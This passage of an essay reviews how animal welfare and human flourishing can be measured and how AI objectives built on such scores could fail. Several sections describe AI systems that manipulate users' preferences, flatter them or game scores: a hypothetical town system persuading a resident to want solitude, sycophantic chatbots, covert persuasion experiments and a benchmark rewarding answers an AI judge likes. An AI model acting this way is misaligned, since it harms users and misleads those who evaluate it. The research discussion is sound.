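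The last three threats are that people will come to care less about farm animals in general, or about some species compared with others, and will eat more animals. Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are speculative for now. They cite an experiment in which people who had just eaten a meat snack thought cows deserved less moral concern than did people who had eaten a plant-based one. The experiment supports one step in a long argument that cheaper meat leads to greater indifference.

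### What the technology can do for animals

Tuyttens and colleagues set out to describe threats, so their list is one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) found that research on poultry technology had focused more on health and welfare than on production. Both accounts can be right, because most of this research has not reached farms. According to a figure cited by Willems and colleagues, 96 percent of poultry systems are still prototypes.

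Earlier detection of illness is the clearest benefit. *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs* describes an experiment with 40 pigs in two rooms. The researchers repeatedly exposed the pigs in one room to a bacterium that causes respiratory disease. From day 8 onward, a score that combined sounds with bodily measurements distinguished the two rooms. Because there was only one room of each kind, the experiment can't show how well the method would work on ordinary farms.

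A measure can also be both easy to take and important to the animal. Dawkins, who proposed asking whether animals are healthy and have what they want, argues in *Active walking in broiler chickens* (2024) that automated assessment should start with sustained, normal walking, because existing cameras can recognise it and people agree that it is a sign of health. Many broilers are lame, so managing them for good walking instead of weight would be a large improvement.

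Some researchers hope to measure animals' feelings directly. Neethirajan's *Affective State Recognition in Livestock* (2022) describes attempts to infer them from faces, calls, heart rates and skin temperature. He acknowledges that most of these measures track how aroused an animal is better than whether it feels good or bad, and that there are no validated benchmarks for emotion in farm animals. In 2025, Foris and colleagues reported that welfare protocols still lacked validated indicators of feeling.

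General-purpose AI models could make it easier to look for new signs, because a user can describe a sign in words instead of training a new program. Foris and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether cows were clean. It was right 71 percent of the time about hind legs and 52 percent about udders, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used only eight pictures of each body part, and much stronger models now exist, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do today. Even if a model recognised every sign perfectly, someone would still have to establish which signs go with which feelings.

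### Letting the animals work the controls

A machine can also respond to what an animal asks for. Browning and Veit describe buttons and sensors that let animals change their own light or temperature, turn on a shower, or get food when they want it. Many animals spend the night without a keeper, so these devices could give them options then. Cows will work as hard to reach an automated brush as they will for fresh food. In one trial, pet parrots could choose another parrot and call it by video.

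These devices don't require anyone to know the right temperature in advance, and a record of how animals use them is evidence of what the animals want. Thirty thousand chickens in one house can't each set the thermostat, but a farmer could give them warmer and cooler areas to choose between. Orangutans became aggressive when they had to compete for a device. Browning and Veit also warn against replacing real companions with screens and against making animals perform tasks for food they need.

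The same machine can increase an animal's control in one way and reduce it in another. Browning and Veit praise milking robots because cows can decide when to be milked. Tuyttens and colleagues object that the robots disrupt cows' tendency to do things together and make farmers more likely to keep cows indoors. If a cow can choose her milking time but is never let outside, she has lost a larger choice than the one she gained.

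### Whose aims do the machines serve?

One limited lesson from precision livestock farming is that people tend to manage what is easy to sense. There are sensors, targets and automatic responses for temperature, and a sensor and an alarm for coughing, but no one has validated a measure of loneliness or boredom for use on farms. The designers of the town's system would be tempted to do the same, since a wristband can record a resident's sleep far more easily than whether the resident has anyone to confide in.

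Machines that tend animals mostly serve farmers, who have to make a living from the animals. Giersberg (2026), in *Seen but overlooked*, observes that when people in animal agriculture discuss fairness, trust or privacy in AI, they mean for the human users. She proposes that vets, behavioural biologists and others speak for the animals when designers make decisions. Foris and colleagues add that who drives development will affect what the systems measure, and that developers with purely commercial aims may spread measures that have little to do with welfare.

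Farms may neglect animals' boredom as much because of farmers' aims as because of the limits of sensors, and these systems can't show how much each contributes. An AI built for the chickens' benefit would have a reason to find out what temperature they prefer and whether they want to go outside, even if meeting those preferences didn't make them grow faster. It would still lack a validated measure of how they feel, and existing farm systems can't show how well it would manage without one.

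## What if the keeper changes the kept instead of their conditions?

Suppose an AI runs a henhouse with the objective of making its hens feel better, and it has a perfect measure of how they feel. It could give the hens more space or breed hens that don't mind crowding. Both would raise the score, and breeding would probably be cheaper.

Designers who add feelings or preferences to a thin objective fix one problem but create another. A system can't keep a dying resident alive by lowering her standards. But if her contentment counts towards its score, it can raise that score either by improving her life or by lowering her standards.

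### Blind hens

The standard example is a line of Rhode Island Red chickens with a natural mutation that leaves them blind from hatching. *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) compared blind and sighted hens at two densities and in two flock sizes. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7 percent more eggs, and each took 44.1 grams less feed a day from the trough. They also had better feathers, interacted less, and were less affected by crowding in their performance. Ali thought they were probably under less stress and might have some commercial value.

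Laying more eggs on less feed is weak evidence of how a hen feels. The feathers are better evidence, because they suggest that the hens pecked one another less. *The Blind Hens’ Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that Ali and Kimberly Cheng, who published the results in 1985, saw no feather pecking or cannibalism among the blind birds. But bodily measurements did not show that these birds were more or less stressed than the others.

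Later studies were less favourable. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, compared 20 sighted chicks with 20 that were blind because of a different mutation. The blind chicks weighed less from two weeks of age, stayed together less and pecked less at their surroundings. They also pecked at the air, stared upwards and walked in circles. In a follow-up that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30 percent of the blind chicks died, compared with 4 percent of the sighted ones. The follow-up also included a third line of chicks that can see at hatching but go blind later. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* concludes that the abnormal behaviour results from complete loss of vision, whether or not a bird could see at first.

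Cheng returned to the original line in *The Effect of Blindness on the Development of Fear Response in Chickens* (October 2026), using a standard test in which someone holds a chicken on its back, lets go and times how long it lies still. Frightened birds lie still for longer. Among 360 birds, the blind ones were harder to get to lie still and generally got up sooner, though by ten weeks blind females were no different from sighted birds.

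The blind birds may have been less afraid, partly because they couldn't see the person handling them. But the mutation also disrupts a chemical messenger that brain cells use to produce this freezing response, so a blind bird could be as frightened as any other but less able to show it. The birds also walked in circles, which Collins and colleagues count as abnormal but Cheng describes as exploration that quickly led the chicks to food and water.

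Researchers validate a sign of fear on ordinary birds. If breeders then change the birds, the sign may no longer mean the same thing, so nobody can tell from the sign alone whether the fear has gone.

### Should farms breed them?

The philosopher Paul Thompson argued in 2008 that even if blind hens did suffer less, people who found the idea of breeding them repellent would have trouble saying why. A utilitarian who wants less suffering should welcome them. Theories of animal rights cover animals that have conscious lives, so they would not cover an animal that breeders had engineered to feel nothing. Thompson thought the usual appeals to disgust or to the integrity of the species were weak too. He tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the character of people who would do such a thing, because it shows arrogance and coldness.

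Bernard Rollin, another philosopher, was more permissive. He thought an animal has a *telos*, a nature that gives it needs, but that people may change this nature if the animal's welfare does not suffer. Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, proposed a rule of "conservation of welfare", under which engineered animals should be "no worse off, in terms of suffering," than the parent stock (quoted in Shriver, 2020, *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*). But the rule is easy to satisfy when the parents live badly, because it compares a blind hen with a sighted hen in the same crowded barn, not with a hen in a better one.

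John Webster, the veterinary scientist behind the Five Freedoms, uses blind hens to argue that welfare can't be all that matters. He thinks people should respect "the pigness of a pig", and that a stall too narrow for normal behaviour insults a sow's nature even if nobody can show she is distressed. Sandøe and colleagues reply that someone who cares only about welfare has two good reasons to oppose blind hens. The hens may not be better off, and farmers who have them may stop looking for better housing. If neither reason applied, and farms were going to keep hens on this scale anyway, Sandøe and colleagues would accept blind hens.

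*Beyond Welfare* (2004) takes a position between these. It argues that respect for an animal's dignity is a reason not to remove a capacity, even when removing it would improve the animal's welfare, though other reasons can outweigh this one. It rejects the claim that removing a capacity always harms the animal.

Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, consider a more extreme case, a pig called Wilbur whom engineers have made unable to feel anything unpleasant. They agree that Wilbur would be better off than pigs on today's farms, but argue that he would be worse off than he could be, because unpleasant feelings make some good things possible. For example, a person absorbed in a difficult climb is somewhere between boredom and anxiety, and Monsó and Hintze suspect that an animal incapable of either could not have that experience. Fear and anger also protect animals and help them deal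 with one another. They would therefore change the conditions pigs live in rather than remove their capacity for unpleasant feelings.

A hen whose parents were both blind never had sight to lose, and if the breeder had chosen other parents, a different hen would have hatched. The choice therefore made no particular hen better or worse off, which philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. Monsó and Hintze avoid it by supposing that engineers changed Wilbur when he was already an embryo. The problem also doesn't arise for the town's present residents, because a system that dulled their wish for company would take something from people who already had it.

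### Quiet animals and restless ones

A keeper can also change animals without breeding them, sometimes without meaning to. In Seligman and Maier's experiments on learned helplessness, the dogs that gave up lay down and whined quietly while the shocks continued. In 1968 Seligman, Maier and James Geer repeatedly dragged some of these dogs over a low barrier to safety until they began to escape by themselves. The dogs still wanted to get away from the shocks, though nobody could have told this from how still they lay.

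In 2012, Carole Fureix and colleagues described something similar in working horses. Some stood with a fixed stare and motionless ears and took little notice of what happened around them. They had less cortisol in their blood than the others, so a stable manager who went by stress hormones alone would have thought them the calmest. But they reacted more strongly to unfamiliar situations.

Restless animals can mislead a keeper in the opposite way. A *stereotypy* is a repetitive movement with no obvious purpose, such as pacing or biting the bars of a stall. In a 2004 review, Georgia Mason, who led the mink experiment, and Naomi Latham found that conditions that produce more stereotypies are usually worse for animals by other measures too. But among animals in the same poor conditions, those that perform stereotypies often do better than those that don't. The movement may give an animal something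 to do, or its rhythm may be calming. It may also be a habit that has outlasted the conditions that caused it.

A sow that bites the bars is evidence that something is or was wrong with the stall, but she may be coping better than the motionless sow beside her. A system that counted stereotypies (repetitive behaviors such as bar-biting) and tried to reduce them could give the sows straw to root in. It could also fit bars that they can't bite, which would lower the count but take away whatever comfort the biting gave them.

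### Preferences that fit the cage

Hens that Dawkins took from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run. People can also come to want what they have. An *adaptive preference* is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available. The philosopher Jon Elster popularized the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without its noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox has lost nothing by going without the grapes. Elster thought this was a serious problem for theories that count only satisfied wants.

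The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in that society were generally among the most deprived. Sen argued that the widows had learned not to think of their own health as something to complain about. A government that used these answers to allocate medical care would have favored the widowers.

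Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, described malnourished women in southern India who did not protest their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. She and Sen concluded that a government should look at what people are able to do and be, not only how satisfied they say they are.

The danger is that officials will dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader objected that people who use the label often treat poor women as if they could not think for themselves. A woman may eat less so that her husband and sons can eat more because she depends on their goodwill and has judged, correctly, that this is the safest way to keep it. She need not believe she deserves less. In that case her choice reflects her options, and an outsider can infer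 very little from it about her values.

Khader kept the concept but narrowed it to preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones. She also wanted aid workers to identify such preferences by talking with the people concerned. Dawkins's hens roughly fit the third criterion, since they came to prefer the run after spending time in it.

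If the town's residents say they don't mind having no elections, they may have stopped wanting a say because they can't have one, or they may want one but see no point in asking a system that ignores them. The designers can't tell which from a satisfaction score, and would have to offer elections to find out.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it, for three reasons. They want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

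An AI scored only on how people feel would be rewarded for building the machine and putting people in it, whether or not they wanted to go in. This extends the problem of the disconnected button to a whole life.

People may be reluctant to enter the machine partly because they prefer whatever they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along. Forty-six percent chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and 87 percent did when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. If reality always mattered more to people than pleasant experience, most of the students should have wanted to leave.

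The samples were small, and a student who stays may be thinking of the friends she would lose. Still, the result weakens Nozick's argument as a proof that pleasure isn't everything. It also makes a practical problem worse, because if people tend to endorse the life they are used to, a system that put them in the machine without asking could later cite their approval.

### Scoring a person who can change

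*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI treat a person's preferences as fixed. In this model, preferences can change, partly because of what the system does. The designers then have to decide whether to rate each step according to the person's past, present or future preferences.

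In an invented example, the town's system keeps a resident at home for two evenings. On the first, it can either stay silent or spend the evening trying to convince her that friends are a nuisance. With her original preferences, she rates a quiet evening alone at 3 and an evening of persuasion at 1. If the persuasion works, from the second evening on she would rate a quiet evening at 9 and, looking back, the evening of persuasion at 8.

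| Preferences used for scoring | System stays silent | System persuades her |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has on each evening | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Those she started with | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Those she ends with | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 + 9 = 17 |

She spends both evenings at home whatever the system does. If it aims for the highest total, it will persuade her under the first and third rules, although her evenings get no better by her original standards.

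Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these two rules. A recommender system that learns from clicks over time is scored by what the user likes at each moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The researchers also analyze a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

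Planning less far ahead helps only sometimes. A system that considered only the first evening would stay silent, because 3 is more than 1. But a recommender that looks one step ahead will show clickbait, since the user loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues' toy examples show what an objective would reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real system can change people enough for this to matter.

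### Two experiments with chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophantic* chatbots, which readily affirm whatever a user thinks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks.

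People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with others, but the chatbot seems to have changed what they compared their friends with. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the difference in satisfaction.

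The effect is small. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56 percent of the time. The main comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than having no chatbot would. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to do harm.

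In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but did not rate its advice as more useful. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would therefore tend to get the sycophantic version, even if nobody there wanted to come between users and their friends. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adds that asking people whether they feel lonely may not reveal the damage, because someone can lose the ability to connect with others before she feels lonely.

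How well deliberate persuasion works depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

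Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points, but Velez and colleagues measured that effect immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded.

The covert chatbot had a weak effect partly because it rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the argument. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people who did encounter it still changed their views much less than those in the open conversation. A passing remark is probably less convincing than a sustained case. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

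This is reassuring about a company that secretly edits its chatbot's instructions while customers can go elsewhere. It is less so about the town, where residents can't switch to a competitor and the system doesn't have to wait for an opening, since it could hold the open conversation every evening. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a system that learned from its own successes might be more persuasive.

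### Which preferences should count?

One remedy is to judge a system by the preferences people had before it influenced them. This gives the right answer in the example of the two evenings, where persuasion scores 4 and silence 6. But it also holds people to views they may have good reason to abandon, just as it would have kept Dawkins's hens in cages. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, approves of while he still approves of unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging those habits.

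Following people's earlier preferences doesn't even prevent a system from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although the life would make him miserable. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it. A child born in the town has no earlier preferences to consult, so a system could raise children to expect no friends without ever having to change anyone's mind.

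Designers could instead use the preferences people would have developed without the system. Those preferences would be very hard to work out if the system had run a town for twenty years. Designers would also give up any chance of the system helping people want better things than they would have on their own.

Another remedy is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed. This handles the fox, who is wrong about the grapes, and the widows, if they didn't know how ill they were. It can also justify giving the caged hens time in the run before asking them to choose. But experience can also create desires. Mink that have used a pool want one, perhaps because they have used it, and trying heroin teaches people about the drug but can also make them crave it. Designers would have to decide which experiences count as information and which as interference. The system would then have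 to predict what an imaginary, better-informed resident would say, and she couldn't object if the prediction was wrong.

The third approach looks at how a preference was formed. On this view, the resident's new love of solitude is objectionable because the system produced it to raise its score. Outsiders can sometimes check this. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so auditors could give the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes. They would have more trouble detecting sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone doesn't argue for giving up one's friends.

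However, all preferences are shaped by something, and a ban on all influence would also ban teaching. Carroll and colleagues examine a rule that lets a system act only if people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, a system can obey this rule only by doing nothing. They also propose a looser rule that lets a system influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of preferences she might come to have. This rule forbids the evening of persuasion, because the resident, judging by her original preferences, rates it below silence. It would allow a tutor whose pupil is glad of the lessons both before and after. But it also lets every possible version of a person veto an influence, including a version who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of these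 kinds and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

Designers can at least find out when a score has risen because people's standards have changed. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people with different amounts of influence. These ratings showed that the Chinese respondents used a lower standard. When the researchers corrected for this, the order reversed.

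The town's designers could ask residents each year to rate the life of an imaginary neighbour who sees a friend once a month. If residents' ratings of the neighbour rise along with their own satisfaction, the increase probably comes from lower standards rather than better lives. The designers would still have to decide whether the new standard was a mistake. They could also give the system no credit for the part of the increase that comes from lower standards. That would remove much of its incentive to lower them, provided it couldn't also teach residents how to rate the neighbour.

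## Can human flourishing be scored well enough to guide an AI?

The town's designers could ask residents how satisfied they are with their lives, as many governments already do. Close to 90 percent of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ask about life satisfaction in national surveys. The guidelines in the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divide the subject into three parts:

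- *life evaluation*, a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it
- *affect*, a person's feelings, usually at a particular time
- *eudaimonia*, a sense of living well, which includes finding one's activities worthwhile and feeling competent and autonomous.

How people feel can differ from how worthwhile they think their lives are. A new parent may be exhausted and worried but think her life very worthwhile, and a resident of the town may be calm all day but think that nothing she does matters.

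The guidelines recommend three core questions, answered from 0 to 10, about satisfaction with life, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and pain over the past week. The 2013 edition also asked how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD (2025) says it moved these questions to an optional module partly because one day may be untypical, which only large samples even out, and partly because more countries will use a shorter survey. It doesn't treat pain as a substitute for every other feeling, but a country that asked only the core questions would not find out whether people were bored or lonely.

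### Six domains of a good life

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, uses a wider list. He chose five domains that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. He includes a sixth, financial and material stability, because it helps people keep the other five. His questionnaire has two questions on each domain.

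The Global Flourishing Study uses this framework to follow about 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), which builds a test for AI from the same domains, cites one of the study's early results. On average across countries, the oldest groups report the greatest happiness and life satisfaction. Death rates would suggest the opposite, since the young are the least likely to die. The result doesn't show that people become happier as they age, because unhappy people may die earlier and older generations may always have been more content. But a government that looked only at survival would miss the gap in happiness between young and old.

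The six domains do not include control over one's own life. Residents of the town who were healthy, cheerful, fond of their neighbours and sure of their purpose could score close to the maximum without ever choosing their own bedtime. The OECD does count a feeling of autonomy as part of eudaimonia, but its core question covers only whether people find what they do worthwhile.

### Does everyone mean the same thing by seven?

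In the Global Flourishing Study's first results, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, although people in Japan live more than ten years longer. People in Japan also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, which may explain some of the gap, so the comparison may exaggerate how much survival figures leave out.

The OECD's guidelines describe several smaller faults in self-reports. People give higher scores by telephone than in person, and often lower ones online. A question about income or discrimination can affect the answer to the next one. Memories of feelings are unreliable, labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate, and bored respondents give the same number to everything. Statistics offices can reduce most of these problems by using standard wording, asking about well-being early in the survey, and labelling only the ends of the scale.

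The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in 2019, arguing that averages can't establish which of two groups is happier without assumptions about how much happiness separates one score from the next. Suppose half the people on North Street answer 5 and half answer 9, while everyone on South Street answers 6. North Street has the higher average, 7 against 6. But if the step from 5 to 6 is the difference between despair and contentment, and the steps above 6 make little difference, South Street is probably happier.

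Other researchers have replied that people would have to use the scale very strangely for most findings to reverse in this way. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people who gave lower numbers for satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line, which would be surprising if the steps on the scale were very different sizes. The OECD reviewed the dispute and concluded that the data are meaningful. I think that is right for large groups within one country, but the case is weaker for ranking countries and weaker still for comparing two individuals. The town's designers also couldn't repeat Kaiser and Oswald's check, because residents can't leave their homes or neighbours however dissatisfied they are.

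The questions may also suit some cultures better than others. Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025) found in *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* that existing surveys do not capture quiet pleasant feelings well, or the well-being people find in their relationships. Newer questions cover these, but evidence that most of them work is limited.

Two of the OECD's rules for statistics offices would be useful in the town. The first is to report the share of people below a threshold as well as the average, because the average can be high even when a minority is miserable. The second is never to accept one person's answers on behalf of another. The OECD means people answering for others in their household, but an AI that predicted residents' answers from their sleep and messages would also be answering for them. If it stopped asking them, nobody would find out when its predictions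 were wrong.

### Grading a chatbot's advice

Animal welfare scientists learned to separate what a keeper provides from how well the animal is doing, to check whether a good overall score hides a severe problem, and to test a measure before trusting it. All three lessons apply to the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues built for Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations.

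The benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, which are VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, for example "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" The scoring works like this:

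1. The tested model answers every question once, without any further conversation.
2. A second AI model, playing an expert such as a financial adviser, judges each piece of advice against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user could act on it. Harmful advice scores 0.
3. Judges for other dimensions also score the advice if they find it relevant. If an answer about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, it can earn a score for relationships.
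4. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three figures: the percentage of correct answers, the average score for advice on that dimension, and the average score for relevant advice on other dimensions.
5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

When Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, though it scored only 43 for faith. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June 2026 results for 36 models, the best of which scored 83 or 84. None of the models reached 90, the level that Hilliard and colleagues treat as strong support for flourishing, though they admit that this threshold is "somewhat arbitrary".

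The benchmark grades a model's answers, not how people's lives go. In the terms of animal welfare science, it assesses care, and only a small part of it. Someone could get excellent advice about isolation from a chatbot and still spend another evening talking to it. The sycophantic chatbots made people less satisfied with their friends over three weeks, and a test of single answers would not detect such an effect. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time.

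The geometric mean is meant to keep strength in one dimension from masking weakness in another, but it does this less well than one might expect.

| Seven dimension scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| o3 in July 2025 (43 for faith, 66 to 88 for the rest) | 73 | 72 |
| Invented model with six scores of 90 and one of 10 | 79 | 66 |
| Invented model with six scores of 90 and one of 0 | 77 | 0 |

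The geometric mean lowered o3's score by less than two points for its weak result on faith. The invented model with a score of 10 would have tied for fourth place in July 2025. Within a dimension, the benchmark also takes an ordinary average of the scores on its questions. It has about 57 open questions on health, so if a model gave dangerous advice on one and good advice on the others, its average for those answers would fall by less than two points. That small drop would hide how much worse off the person who followed the dangerous advice would be, just as a herd's score can hide what happens to its worst-off cows.

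Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with those of human experts, and later results suggest that the scores are unstable. Gloo kept the same judge models, but between December 2025 and June 2026 one judge began to treat far more of a model's answers as relevant to faith. Gloo doesn't know why. Over the same period, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with fixed answers fell from 83 to 37 percent.

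Those questions were already suspect. Each describes two actions and asks which of them are clearly wrong. In July 2025, four models got fewer than 10 percent right, though guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent. Scores that low probably reflect problems with the questions or the marking more than the models' grasp of morality.

The rise in scores since July 2025 isn't reliable evidence of progress either. The average score for faith rose from 35 in July to 79 in December, but changes to the test or to the set of models could explain the jump. For now, the benchmark is a reasonable way to find topics on which a model gives poor advice. Training a model to maximise its benchmark score would mostly teach it to give answers that another AI model scores highly.

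### A return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues, two of whom work at VanderWeele's Harvard program, propose measuring what happens to people. Their *Flourishing Metrics* cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They think surveys alone are too slow and expensive to keep up with AI, so they add figures that institutions already collect, such as sickness absence, volunteering and air quality.

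Each person or organisation gets a *state vector*, a list of six scores. The *aggregate function* combines these into a single number for a whole population:

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ωₙFₙ

Here F₁ is the flourishing of the first person, and the weight ω₁ is how much that person counts, so a society could give more weight to people who are badly off. A second version of the formula weights the six dimensions instead of the people. *Return on Flourishing* is the change in F divided by the resources spent to produce it.

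For instance, suppose the town's system proposes a stricter bedtime and the designers weight the six dimensions equally. Physical well-being rises from 60 to 90, relational well-being falls from 60 to 40, and nothing else changes. F rises by (30 − 20)/6, or about 1.7. If the policy costs 5 units, its return is about 0.33, so the policy looks like a success even though residents see much less of their friends.

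Ruan and colleagues anticipate this problem. They would normally approve or expand a use of AI only if it meets five conditions:

- The overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group that the change substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
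- No feasible alternative does better.

If the residents had agreed that relational well-being must not fall below 50, the bedtime would fail. These rules guard against hidden losses much better than the benchmark's geometric mean, but they still protect dimensions and groups rather than individuals. A few desperate people spread across several contented groups might not pull any score below its threshold.

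The metrics mix outcomes, such as pain and loneliness, with things that institutions provide, such as healthcare coverage and the availability of support services. Some figures are also ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues note that more people may use a support service because they are in more distress or because the service has become easier to reach. Nobody has calibrated the proposal's weights or tried the method in a field trial.

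The ratio could mislead an AI even if every measure were perfect. A project that costs 1 unit and raises F by 1 has a higher return than a clinic that costs 100 units and raises F by 50, so a system told to maximise the return would choose the small project.

Ruan and colleagues include flourishing in an AI's objective with the formula R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit or some other conventional target, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. With fixed weights, a large enough profit could make up for any loss of flourishing, which their five conditions forbid. But they state that Return on Flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function" and should not override rights or duties. The proposal makes most sense as a set of rules for people deciding whether to keep using an AI system, because it would lose most of its safeguards as an objective for the system itself.

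### Many centres of oversight

The paper *Positive Alignment*, which describes today's safety work as a floor without a ceiling, proposes a research programme rather than a way to score flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to stay safe while actively supporting flourishing, in ways users largely define for themselves. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else has set for her. On their view, if a student asks an AI tutor to withhold answers until she has tried each problem, the tutor could refuse her when she is tired and wants the answer. Imposing the rule against her wishes would be paternalistic.

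Laukkonen and colleagues argue that no single institution should decide what flourishing means for everyone. Reasonable communities disagree about it, and their disagreements don't reliably go away. Knowledge of what makes a particular life go well is also scattered among the people living such lives. Nobody could write a definition that covered every future situation, so a central authority would have to keep filling the gaps with its own judgement. They therefore think that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They give China as an example of the central approach, since its law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

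In their alternative, developers would build adaptable general models, and communities, professions and companies would add their own layers of values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for example, and independent auditors would check whether the model followed the package's values. Groups could copy and change a set of values or switch to another.

Some evidence suggests that the public can take part in this work. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about a thousand people draft principles for a language model. The model trained on them showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI also changed parts of its rules for model behaviour after surveying more than a thousand people worldwide, but it rejected some of their proposals as too risky. The company kept the final say,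 so the survey was a consultation and did not create a second centre of power. Neither project measured whether people's lives improved.

Laukkonen and colleagues do want to measure outcomes. They criticise the Flourishing AI Benchmark for assessing single answers, and propose following users over long periods to see whether an AI helps them grow or makes them dependent. For a quicker sign, researchers could check whether people can later do a task alone after an AI has helped them with it. Both tests are sensible, and the second resembles Špinka's idea of competence-building agency in animals. But Laukkonen and colleagues don't validate any of the measures they propose, and they acknowledge that few of the institutions they describe have been tried at scale.

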